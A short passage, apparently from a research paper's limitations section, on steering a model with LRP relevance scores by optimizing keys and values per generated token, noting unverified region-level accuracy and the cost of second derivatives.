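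The results show that relevance is a useful signal for changing the model's behaviour, but they don't show that the scores of individual image regions are accurate. The method also loses much of LRP's speed. For every token the model generates, it takes several optimization steps to adjust the keys and values, and each step requires the gradient of the relevance scores, and therefore second derivatives.
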